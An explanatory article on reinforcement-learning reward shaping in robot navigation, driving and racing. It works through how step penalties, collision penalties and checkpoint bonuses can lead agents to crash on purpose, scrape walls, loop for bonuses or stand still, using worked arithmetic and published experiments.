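# Reward shaping with step penalties, collision penalties and checkpoint rewards, and how it can distort what agents learn

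## How do step, collision and checkpoint rewards work together?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards and penalties to the reward that defines the task, so that the agent finds good behaviour sooner. In robot navigation, racing and driving, designers usually add a small penalty for every time step, a penalty for every collision, and a bonus for getting closer to the goal or passing a checkpoint. These additions can determine whether the agent learns the task at all. But the agent maximises them along with the task reward, so poorly chosen values can teach it to crash on purpose, scrape along walls or circle to collect bonuses.

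At each time step, the agent observes a *state* (for a robot, its position, its speed and the distance to nearby obstacles) and chooses an *action*, such as turning left or driving forward. The environment then moves to a new state and returns one number, the *reward*. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compares this feedback to a course grade, which goes up when a student does well but doesn't contain the right answers. The agent has to find those by trial and error. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it learns by adjusting that policy over many attempts.

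An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state*, such as the goal or a fatal crash, or when it hits a *time limit*. The agent can earn nothing more after a terminal state, but an agent stopped by the time limit could have gone on receiving rewards or penalties. Designers treat timeouts in different ways. *LCLA* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by plain-language instructions, treats a timeout as an interruption, separate from success and collision. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) treats it as an outcome and gives the robot up to one point for how close it got to the goal.

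What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards weighted down:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value; at γ = 0.95, it counts for about 0.6%. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return under the reward as written, even if the designer would hate that policy.

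### Why designers add anything to the task reward

The *task reward* defines what the designer wants done. It is often *sparse*, meaning it arrives only at rare events such as reaching the goal. A *dense* reward arrives at most or all steps. A *shaping reward* is anything the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. It can be dense, such as a reward for every metre of progress, or fairly sparse, such as a bonus at a doorway.

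An agent can't learn from a sparse reward until it reaches that reward by chance. Suppose a robot picks one of four moves at random at every step, and its route has ten places where one move is safe and the other three end in a fatal crash. The probability that it chooses correctly at all ten and reaches the goal is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Over 100,000 episodes, there is roughly a 91% chance that the robot never reaches the goal. In that case, if only reaching the goal is rewarded, every episode returns zero and the learning algorithm has no information for ranking one policy above another.

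The same random robot is much more likely to succeed in a more forgiving world. Suppose it is in a long straight corridor, where two of its four moves only bump the side walls and the other two take it forward or back. It gets 30 cells ahead of its start within 200 steps in about 0.3% of episodes. Learning from so few successes is slow but possible.

Actual training runs can start nearly as badly as the harsher case suggests. In *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) trained a small underwater vehicle in simulation to cross a rectangular area with about ten obstacles. In the earliest iterations, it succeeded in four of every 10,000 attempts. If the only reward had been at the exit, the algorithm would have had only those four crossings to learn from at the start. The vehicle's success rate later settled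 at around 74%.

Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky tested the effect of adding a checkpoint reward for a simulated robot that travels through city streets among pedestrians and cyclists. A conventional path planner marks its route with a checkpoint every 15 metres. They trained two versions with the same network, data and settings, but only one earned a reward of 0.3 for each new checkpoint. On 1,000 test episodes, the version with the bonus reached the goal 83.6% of the time, against 61.5% without it, and the collision rates were close (12.3% and 13.0%). Both versions received the positions of the upcoming checkpoints as inputs, so extra information can't explain the gap. However, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky report only one trained policy per setting, and reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal from run to run, so the exact size of the gain should be treated with some caution. Both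 versions also began by imitating 3,000 demonstration episodes, which reduced the need for random exploration and may help explain why the robot often reached the goal even without the bonus.

### The general scheme, and a robot to try it on

Most hand-built navigation rewards are some version of this:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - c_{\text{step}} - c_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}] + w\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{new checkpoint}]$$

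Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step t, and each bracketed **1** equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The other letters are weights the designer picks.

The *per-step penalty* $c_{\text{step}}$ encourages the agent to finish quickly. *GLST* (2026), a system for robots that visit a chain of goals one after another, includes a constant per-step penalty to discourage idling and needless detours. Terminology varies. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that learn to move among people, uses "step reward" for an encouragement to keep acting towards the goal, and lists penalties for running over time separately. Some designers reward movement instead of penalizing each step. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car-like robot trying to get out of a tight dead end receives a small reward for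 speed and for turning, to stop it from freezing.

The *collision penalty* $c_{\text{coll}}$ lowers the agent's reward when it hits something. The dead-end robot loses 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash, and gains 500 for getting out. Its designers made these numbers large so that safety would outweigh any gain from the small movement terms. A bump can leave the car in a position it can't recover from, and on a real robot it can break the sensors.

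The *progress reward* $w(d_{t-1} - d_t)$ rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal since the last step and, in the form above, penalizes it equally for moving the same distance away. *LCLA* uses that form with a weight of 15. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) drops the penalty for retreating because the task is to steer a simulated robot arm around two pillars, and a good detour sometimes leads away from the goal. *GLST* rewards the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been so far. The *checkpoint reward* b also rewards progress, but in larger amounts and at places where the designer already knows the route should go.

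The weights matter mostly in relation to each other. For example, a robot has to reach a goal in a building. Reaching the goal gives +10 and ends the episode. Each step gives −0.1, each collision gives −1, and a checkpoint on the way gives +2. There is no separate progress term. The intended route takes 30 steps with no collisions. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and γ = 1, so late rewards count as much as early ones.

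On the intended route the robot pays 30 × 0.1 = 3 for its steps and collects the checkpoint and the goal:

$$10 - 3 + 2 = +9$$

Without the checkpoint, the same route returns 10 − 3 = +7.

The best policy depends on the ratios between these rewards and penalties, so multiplying them all by a hundred would not change it. One collision cancels out the benefit of saving ten steps, and the checkpoint reward equals the penalty for twenty steps. So if clipping a corner once saves the robot eleven steps, clipping it gives the higher return. Nobody wrote that trade-off down as a rule, but it follows from the ratio of the collision penalty (1) to the step penalty (0.1). Published reward schemes contain such ratios too. In a stripped-down version of Hao's reward, the arm loses 0.05 per step and another 0.2 for each step spent inside a pillar (the simulated pillars aren't solid). Each step of contact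 therefore adds the same penalty as four steps of delay, leaving aside a separate penalty for distance from the goal. Hao's full reward also penalizes being close to a pillar. Inside one, that penalty is about 1.5 per step, which raises the added penalty for each step of contact to the equivalent of about 34 steps of delay.

The designer also chooses whether a collision ends the episode. The robot example leaves this open because both versions are common. The choice makes a large difference because if a collision ends the episode, the agent receives no later rewards or penalties.

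### Two published schemes

The reward designs for the underwater vehicle and for a model that navigates city pavements both differ considerably from the simple formula. In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) first trained the pavement model to imitate about 100 hours of navigation data, mostly real-world recordings, and then improved it with reinforcement learning in simulated streets.

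| | Underwater vehicle | Urban navigation model |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | bonus, episode ends | +2000, episode ends |
| Collision | penalty, episode ends | −200, episode ends |
| Leaving the permitted area | same penalty as a collision, episode ends | −10, episode ends |
| Progress or closeness | payment on each step that gains ground | up to 1 per step on each of two distance scales, rising near the goal |
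| Checkpoints | bonuses at 25, 50 and 75% of the course | none |
| Closeness to obstacles | none | at most −0.02 per step |
| Smoothness and route | none | −0.005 × change of heading, −0.00005 × deviation from the reference path |
| Per-step penalty | none | none |
| Discount factor γ | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Neither scheme has a step penalty. Instead, the discount factor encourages the agent to reach bonuses quickly. At γ = 0.95, a bonus loses half its value for every 13 or 14 steps of delay.

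Mari and colleagues give the vehicle's bonuses and penalties as symbols, without numbers, but the lowest average return in their training record was −8.69. Failure is the only event with a negative reward, so its penalty must be at least that large. In the formula as printed, the progress reward for a forward step is proportional to the share of the course already covered rather than the distance gained in that step, so a step near the exit earns more than the same step near the entrance. Moving backwards is neither rewarded nor penalized, so the vehicle might be able to earn the reward for the same stretch twice. The finished policy crossed the course in 55 of 100 test episodes, hit something in 17 and left the area in 28. A standard obstacle-avoidance planner managed 8 crossings on the same courses.

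The urban model gives 2000 for reaching the goal, while other terms are in the thousandths. The large bonus is easier to understand given that the closeness terms add reward at every step, so an agent could keep collecting them by parking next to the goal and never finishing. At γ = 0.99, parking there forever would yield at most 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 from the two distance scales, a tenth of the goal bonus. With a goal bonus of 100, parking could have yielded more than finishing.

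Discounting also shrinks the 2000 reward when the goal is far off. From about 229 steps away, it is worth 200, the same size as the penalty for an immediate collision. The −10 penalty for leaving the walkable area is more debatable. If an agent must either drive off the pavement or hit something, the penalty for driving off is twenty times smaller. That seems right for a slow robot next to a lawn, but it would be a strange preference next to a busy road.

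On test courses with static obstacles, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 42% to 57%. A variant that He and colleagues list only as PPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm), which apparently skipped the imitation stage, reached 2%. If that reading is correct, the dense reward terms did little for an agent that started untrained, and the model's ability to find the goal came mostly from imitation. The comparison doesn't isolate any single reward term, so it can't show which ones helped.

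### Terms that state the aim and terms that guide

When judging a reward scheme, it's more useful to ask why each term is there than whether it is "dense" or "sparse", which describes only when the reward arrives. Some terms define what the designer wants, such as reaching the goal or leaving a pedestrian unharmed. Others are there only to help the agent learn to achieve it. One way to tell them apart is to ask which terms the designer would still need if the agent always found the optimal policy for any reward. The designer would keep the terms that define the aim and could delete those that only guide learning.

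In the robot example, the +10 and some penalty for collisions clearly pass that test. The +2 for the checkpoint passes only if visiting that spot is part of the robot's job, as it would be on patrol. Similarly, for chess, *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on a standard textbook, recommends +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for capturing pieces, because a program that earns points for pawns may go after them and lose the game.

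Hao trained an arm with a reward that included a progress term and a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. Without the progress term, the arm kept almost the same distance from the pillars (46 millimetres on average, against 48 with the full reward) and reached the goal safely almost as often. When Hao removed the closeness penalty, the distance fell below 10 millimetres. Each figure averages 30 training runs. The progress term was a guide, and it was redundant because the reward already penalised distance from the goal at every step. The closeness penalty was meant to create a safety margin, and Hao says that it changes the optimal policy by design.

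The two kinds of term can go wrong in different ways. A term that represents an aim can be the wrong size, as when the collision penalty is too small compared with the reward lost by taking a detour. A guiding term has no correct size in itself, and mainly needs to leave the best policy under the task reward unchanged. A mathematical recipe called *potential-based shaping* guarantees this, but many of the bonuses in use don't follow it. Guiding terms can also add up to a large share of the reward. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's routes are at least 150 metres long, so a robot passes about ten checkpoints and earns about 3 points from them, as much as the basic reward for arriving.

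The per-step penalty is hard to classify because its purpose varies. If a customer is waiting or a battery is draining, each step does real harm, and the designer should be able to defend treating ten steps as equal to one collision. If the 0.1 penalty is there only to stop the robot from dawdling, the designer never meant to set that exchange rate, but the robot will still optimise for it.

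## When does a per-step penalty make an agent give up?

When every step carries the same penalty, the shortest successful route has the highest return. From here on, the robot example leaves out the checkpoint reward. The robot earns +7 if it reaches its goal in 30 steps, and +6 if it takes a detour that adds ten steps. The designer can reward the robot for finding the shortest route without knowing that route or its length.

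Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target quickly and stay there. Some agents received −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and stopped. Others received either a dense reward for being close to the target or +1 for each step spent on it. The penalized agents learned more slowly and more erratically, but by the end of training they reached the target roughly three times faster on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, averaged over 30 runs.

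In that experiment, an arm could end the episode, and so stop the penalties, only by reaching the target. If it ran out of time, Vasan and colleagues moved it to a new starting position, penalized it for the reset and let the same episode continue. In their worked example, an arm times out three times after 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then reaches the target in 25 steps, for a return of −385.

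Discounting also favours speed, but it only shrinks a positive reward towards zero, so a failed attempt earns zero and is no worse than not trying. With a step penalty, a failed attempt has a negative return, and a long failure is worse than a short one.

If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, this difference doesn't affect the optimal policy. Suppose the agent pays c per step and receives R on reaching the goal at step T. Its return is

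$$G = \gamma^{T-1}R - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\left(\frac{R}{\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second grows as T gets smaller. So the best policy has the highest average γ^T, whether c is 0.1 or zero. This no longer holds if the agent can end the episode in some other way.

### When crashing early pays

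Suppose a collision ends the episode and costs C. The agent can crash now, or carry on for another N steps on average, with probability p of reaching the goal. Carrying on returns pR − cN if failed attempts run out of time, so crashing pays when

$$C < cN - pR$$

In other words, the crash penalty is smaller than the step costs still to come, minus the expected goal reward. With discounting, the condition becomes

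$$C < \mathbb{E}\left[c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{N-1}R\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\right]$$

where N is now the actual number of steps in each possible outcome and 𝔼 means the average over those outcomes.

For the robot, success returns +7, wandering until the time limit returns −20, and an immediate crash returns −1 (ignoring the cost of the step itself). Trying is better than crashing when 7p − 20(1 − p) > −1, which means the robot has to succeed about 70% of the time. Discounting lowers that threshold because the costs of a long failure mostly lie far in the future:

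| Discount factor | Success in 30 steps | Timeout after 200 steps | Immediate crash | Success rate at which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | −20 | −1 | 70% |
| 0.99 | +4.9 | −8.7 | −1 | 57% |
| 0.95 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1 | 37% |

A shorter time limit also helps. With a limit of 50 steps and no discounting, the penalties in an episode that times out total only 5, and trying is worthwhile at a success rate of one in three. But if the limit is too short, an untrained robot may never find the goal.

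On a long enough route, crashing is the optimal policy. Without discounting, a perfect robot whose goal is 110 steps away earns 10 for reaching it and loses 11 in step penalties. Its total of −1 is the same as for crashing immediately, and any longer route is worse than crashing. A designer who tunes these weights in a small building and then moves the robot to a large one could get this result without changing them.

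At 30 steps, the optimal policy is the intended one, and it beats crashing by 8 points. But an untrained robot almost never reaches the goal, so nearly all its early episodes end in either a crash, which scores −1, or long wandering, which scores −20. The learning algorithm therefore makes the actions that led to crashes more likely than those that led to wandering. As the robot crashes sooner and more reliably, it explores less and becomes even less likely to discover that reaching the goal scores +7. A robot can therefore learn to crash even when the optimal policy is to reach the goal.

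### A car and a wolf that learned to crash

*Reward Redesign*, a page of notes from a project on mixed traffic (automated cars sharing a road with simulated human drivers), describes a case where this seems to have happened. The reward penalised the automated car at every step for errors in speed and spacing and for heavy use of the accelerator or brakes. No term could be positive, and the total was about −0.5 per step, or −2,500 over a 5,000-step episode. A collision ended the episode with a penalty of only 1, and the car learned to collide early.

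Discounting makes the comparison less extreme. At γ = 0.99, the future penalties add up to at most 50, which is still fifty times the collision penalty. The penalties for driving badly made crashing attractive to a car that hadn't yet learned to drive. A perfect driver would have had no reason to crash, because every penalty falls to zero at the target speed and spacing.

The simulator's safety checks initially hid the faulty incentive. They braked whenever the car was about to hit the one in front, and the car learned to accelerate constantly and rely on the simulator to control its speed. In one test, the simulator overrode 99.1% of the car's speed commands. The collisions appeared after the project switched those checks off. This evidence comes from one project's own notes, without peer review or a controlled comparison, but the arithmetic makes the explanation plausible.

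A simple game used the same reward weights as the robot. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's summary of a Chinese article, describes wolves that gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. Over the first 20,000 training iterations, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the rock, which killed them.

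Ten seconds of chasing without a catch carried the same penalty as hitting the rock, but a wolf didn't need to be very good at hunting for it to be the better choice. A wolf that chases for 20 seconds and hits the rock if it fails scores better on average than one that hits the rock immediately, as long as it catches a sheep more than about 18% of the time. One of the designers said the main problem was too little training, and the wolves did eventually learn to catch sheep. That fits a reward scheme under which hunting is the best policy but wolves start out too unskilled to benefit from it. More training won't always help, though, because an agent that crashes immediately every time gets no new evidence about the alternatives.

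### Why a positive reward per step causes the opposite problem

If the robot *earned* 0.1 per step, the intended route would return 13, while wandering for all 200 steps would return 20. The best plan would be to reach the goal on the last step, which would return 30. With discounting and no time limit, an agent that earns b per step should finish promptly only if the goal reward is greater than γb/(1 − γ). For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 9.9, so the robot's goal reward of 10 is barely enough.

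The car in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* has an incentive of this kind, because its movement rewards never total less than zero on any step and it can collect them by shuttling back and forth. At one point per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would earn at most 100 that way, well below the 500 it gets for escaping. A higher movement reward or a γ closer to 1 would narrow the gap.

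Adding a constant b to every reward can change what the agent should do in a task that ends, but not in an endless discounted task. In the endless case, the constant adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, where γ is the discount factor, so their ranking stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this in a more general result for endless discounted tasks. In an episode, the agent receives the constant only until the end. Without discounting, this adds b times the length of the episode to the return, and the agent can influence that length.

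A terminal state is usually modelled as one that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward forever. Adding a constant to all the other rewards doesn't change that zero, so ending the episode becomes more or less attractive by comparison. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent avoids certain death if no reward is negative and seeks it if every reward is negative.

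The same problem can arise when the reward is learned from data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a way of learning from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits those preferences. But if the function is then used as a reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether the agent gets more total reward by ending the task sooner.

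### The hidden bonus in imitation learning

In *adversarial imitation learning*, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent earns more reward when its actions look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that one common formula for this reward is always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and another is always negative, which encourages it to end the episode early.

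The smallest example from Kostrikov and colleagues has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes back to state 1 once before finishing. With the values they give for the positive formula, the reward is about 0.30 for the first move, about 0.48 for the final move and close to zero for the move backwards. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.77 and the loop has a return of 1.06, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. A reward meant to teach the agent to copy the expert therefore favours the loop.

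A better discriminator wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for anything else. At γ = 0.99, copying a 30-step expert route earns 26 times that reward after discounting. An agent that could loop forever, repeating an expert action every second step, would earn about 50 times the reward.

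Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator that gave the same positive reward for everything. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration. The constant reward contained no information about how to hop, but the agent collected more of it by staying upright. A good Hopper score is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from its expert. On two robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the always-positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

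To fix this, they also learned a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of setting that reward to zero. The agent then gets credit for ending an episode when the expert would have ended it. With this change, it quickly learned the arm tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the method turns a finite task into an endless one and needs extra code to add the new states.

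### What should happen when time runs out?

Many learning algorithms *bootstrap*, which means that they learn after each step, before the episode ends, by adding the reward just received to their own estimate of the next state's value. For a terminal state, they set that estimate to zero. If the designer treats a timeout as terminal too, the algorithm counts no rewards or penalties beyond it, so running out of time seems to end the step penalties.

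*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends handling a time limit according to its purpose. If the real task has a deadline, the agent should know how much time is left. If the limit only restarts training from varied positions, the algorithm should bootstrap at the timeout as it would after any other step.

They illustrated the difference in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, standing still carried none, and the agent had three steps. An agent given the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it. Otherwise it gave up and stood still, which was the right decision because moving would only have added penalties. An agent not given the remaining time headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time. When the algorithm bootstrapped at timeouts, the agent always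 headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a deadline.

Mishandling timeouts can also make an agent idle. On Hopper, which gives a bonus for every step the robot stays up, an agent trained without a time input or discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus. In another experiment, Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at timeouts and trained the robot on episodes of just 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

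Bootstrapping at timeouts doesn't remove the incentive to crash. At γ = 0.99, a robot that would otherwise wander forever now faces −10 instead of −8.7, which raises the success rate it needs from 57% to about 61%. *Reward Redesign* also tried treating the collision as an interruption, so that the algorithm would estimate what the car would have earned afterwards. In principle, this keeps the future costs in the calculation, but the car never drives on after a collision, so the algorithm has no direct experience to base that estimate on.

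An explicit penalty for timeouts can make crashing more attractive. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a self-driving system loses 10 if it takes too long to make progress. The collision penalty is 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, so below 9 m/s (about 32 km/h) it is smaller than the timeout penalty. A stuck car would lose only 2 by bumping into something at 1 m/s. A car that can still move might do better by driving on, because it also earns a reward for distance covered.

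### How to remove the incentive to crash

The most direct remedy is a crash penalty larger than the sum of the step penalties that could remain. For the robot, that means more than 20 without discounting, or more than 10 at γ = 0.99. *Reward Redesign* argues that no fixed penalty is a robust solution because the right size depends on episode length and reward scale. That is only partly true with discounting, because the remaining step penalties can't total more than c/(1 − γ), however long the episode. The designer still has to recalculate the crash penalty after changing c or γ. A large crash penalty also punishes every failed attempt more heavily, which can teach the agent to stand still to avoid contact.

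The designer can also let the episode continue after a crash. The robot would then lose 1 for the collision and still be penalized for its remaining steps, so it would gain nothing by crashing. Hao chose this design after preliminary runs in which collisions ended the episode. In those runs, the arm collided in every episode when there was no penalty for being close to a pillar. If the runs used Hao's final weights, the step penalties over 100 steps added up to 5 and the penalty for a collision was 0.2, so the arm had a strong incentive to crash. But every straight line from the start to a goal passed through a pillar, so an arm that simply headed for the goal would also have crashed.

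Hao let the episode continue after a collision, but the arm could then pass through a pillar and still reach the goal. Arms that collided in 80% of episodes had a success rate close to 100%, so Hao counted only the collision-free successes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars also carry on after a collision. They gain 1 for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 each time they collide or leave the road, so two penalties outweigh the goal. There is also no step penalty for them to escape. A real robot may be unable to carry on after a crash, but the designer could treat the crash as Vasan and colleagues treated a timeout, by resetting the robot, penalizing it for the reset and continuing the same episode until it reaches the goal.

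*Reward Redesign* proposes making the reward positive instead. It subtracts the driving cost from the worst possible cost and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for a collision. A car that crashes then loses all its future rewards. This suits a task in which the car should keep driving indefinitely, but in a task with a finish line it would encourage the car to delay finishing. It can also give good and mediocre driving very similar rewards. In the project's four-car example, the worst possible cost is about 876 per step, so a car with a cost of 50, equivalent to the original −0.5, would still score 0.94, compared with 1 for perfect driving.

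MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid-world tasks, penalizes time only when the agent succeeds. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × steps/limit for success and 0 for failure. With a limit of 200, the robot would get 0.865 for arriving in 30 steps and 0.1 for arriving on the last step. Crashing early can never have a higher expected reward than an attempt with some chance of success. However, a crash is penalized no more than any other failure, so the robot does better to accept a 10% risk of crashing and arrive in 30 steps (an expected reward of 0.78) than to arrive safely in 60 (0.73).

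This reward is also sparse, so an agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing from it. Vasan and colleagues had the same problem with their constant penalty, so they checked how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance. They judged ten times in 20,000 steps to be enough, and adjusted the time limit until the agent reached the goal that often. Four real robots then learned their tasks from camera images within two to three hours, with no reward for progress.

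## Why do collision penalties produce agents that scrape walls or stand still?

An agent trained with a collision penalty may still learn to hit things because contact helps it turn or slow down. It may instead avoid contact but pass obstacles with almost no *clearance*, the gap between the agent and the obstacle's surface, or it may stand still. These behaviors need different remedies because they have different causes. Scraping a wall or skimming past it is often the best policy under the reward as written, whereas an agent that stands still has usually failed to find a better available policy.

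### When a bump is worth the time it saves

With the robot's penalties, a bump that doesn't end the episode increases the total reward whenever it saves more than ten steps. If the robot can reach its goal in 30 steps by clipping a corner or in 45 by going around it, the first route gives a total of 10 − 3 − 1 = +6 and the second gives 10 − 4.5 = +5.5.

Whether a bump saves any time depends on whether the robot stops or slides. If it stops dead, it usually wastes a step as well as incurring the penalty. If it slides along the wall, it loses very little time by steering carelessly. Many simulators let agents slide because this makes video games easier for people to control. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) found that agents trained in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, exploited sliding to take paths that seemed to run straight through walls. Simulator scores therefore predicted performance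 on a real robot poorly, and predicted it better once the researchers turned sliding off. A real robot can't slide like this because its bump sensors force it to stop, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out.

Habitat still has sliding on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) checked the code of several navigation methods and found that sliding was turned off in all but one. Turning it off removes its benefit directly. A designer who tried to discourage sliding with a collision penalty instead would have to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the time that sliding saves.

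### Should a collision end the episode?

If a collision ends the episode, the robot loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. With 20 steps to go, that is 10 for reaching the goal minus 2 in step penalties, or 8, on top of the collision penalty of 1. The collision now reduces the total reward by as much as 90 extra steps would, and it can't serve as a shortcut because the robot never reaches the goal. However, the robot gets no practice at recovering from contact, and an unskilled robot may learn to crash early to avoid further step penalties. Letting the episode continue solves both problems, but a collision then reduces the reward by only as much as ten extra steps again.

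Some designers choose a middle option. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turns sliding off and allows 40 collisions in a 200-step episode before counting the episode as a failure. If there is no other penalty for contact, an agent could bump into something on one step in five and still succeed.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) also lets the robot drive on until it has used up a collision budget, but the learning algorithm treats each collision as if it had ended the episode. The algorithm therefore values the action that caused the collision at the penalty alone, so later rewards can't offset it. If the robot hits something again on the next step, it gets another penalty. If it gets free, the algorithm discards that step of experience, because a collision ends the trial in testing and the robot will never need to continue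 from there.

Ignoring the steps after a collision stops the robot from accepting a collision to take a shortcut. But if each step also carries a penalty, this would restore the incentive to crash, because the penalties for later steps would no longer count.

### Racing cars that used walls instead of brakes

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to drive fast laps alone in a realistic PlayStation racing game. Ten times a second, the agent received a reward for the distance it had gained along the centre line of the track. Without a penalty for touching walls, it scraped along them instead of braking for sharp curves.

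Discounting helps explain why agents scrape walls instead of braking. Braking loses distance immediately, while the benefit of leaving the curve cleanly comes later. Fuchs and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for the other, which halved a reward's value for every three and a half to four seconds of delay. They added the wall penalty to counteract this bias towards short-term gains.

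A fixed penalty didn't work. When it was weak, the car ignored it. When it was strong, the car braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. Fuchs and colleagues then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - c_w\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_t\rVert^2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{touching a wall}]$$

with $c_w$ = 0.0005. Squared speed is proportional to kinetic energy, and they justify the choice by the fact that a car with more energy loses more when it hits a wall.

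The arithmetic suggests another reason why this form is easier to learn from. Assume that progress is in metres and speed in metres per second, and compare the squared-speed penalty with a fixed penalty of 1.25 per step, which matches it at 50 m/s:

| Speed while touching the wall | Progress per step | Reward with squared-speed penalty | Reward with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | +0.49 | −0.75 |
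| 20 m/s | 2.0 | +1.80 | +0.75 |
| 50 m/s | 5.0 | +3.75 | +3.75 |

Under the fixed penalty, a slow car early in training that keeps touching the wall scores below zero, and it can score exactly zero by parking. Under the squared-speed penalty, the same car still gains by moving. Braking too late to avoid the wall also helps, because halving the car's speed before contact cuts the squared-speed penalty by three quarters. Slowing down reduces a fixed per-step penalty only if the car avoids the wall or gets away from it sooner.

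With the squared-speed penalty, the car beat the fastest human lap in all three combinations of car and track. In one combination, it took 75.913 seconds, while the best of about 52,000 players took 76.062. Fuchs and colleagues describe the failures of the other penalties only briefly, without a measured comparison, so it's unclear how much tuning a fixed penalty would need to work.

Scaling the collision penalty with speed came from earlier work on robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) combined a collision cost based on squared speed with a predicted collision probability, which it raised when the model's uncertainty was high. This encouraged the robot to move slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and let it speed up where the model predicted a clear path with little uncertainty.

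Later Gran Turismo agents also had a wall penalty. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes a speed-dependent penalty for every time step that its agent, GT Sophy, spent touching a barrier. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) multiplied the time in contact by the car's speed. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the agent lost a fixed amount of reward for every metre it scraped. They wanted to stop the car from using walls to change direction quickly, and *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) gives the same reason for its barrier penalty. That agent also had separate penalties for hitting the cars it raced against.

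Besides speed, the force of the impact can measure how bad a collision is. *GLST* proposes a penalty that grows with this force, either smoothly or in steps at chosen thresholds. A robot would then be penalized much less for brushing a door frame than for driving into it.

### Why the best path almost touches the obstacle

Even if a contact penalty scales with speed or force, it is zero for a near miss. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Imamura, Seno and colleagues, 2021) used the same squared-speed penalty for a car controlled from images of the game screen. The car learned to narrowly miss the inner wall on most corners, and its lap times placed it in the top 10% of about 28,000 players. Driving that close is useful in racing, but the same incentive would lead a delivery robot to pass within a millimetre of shelves.

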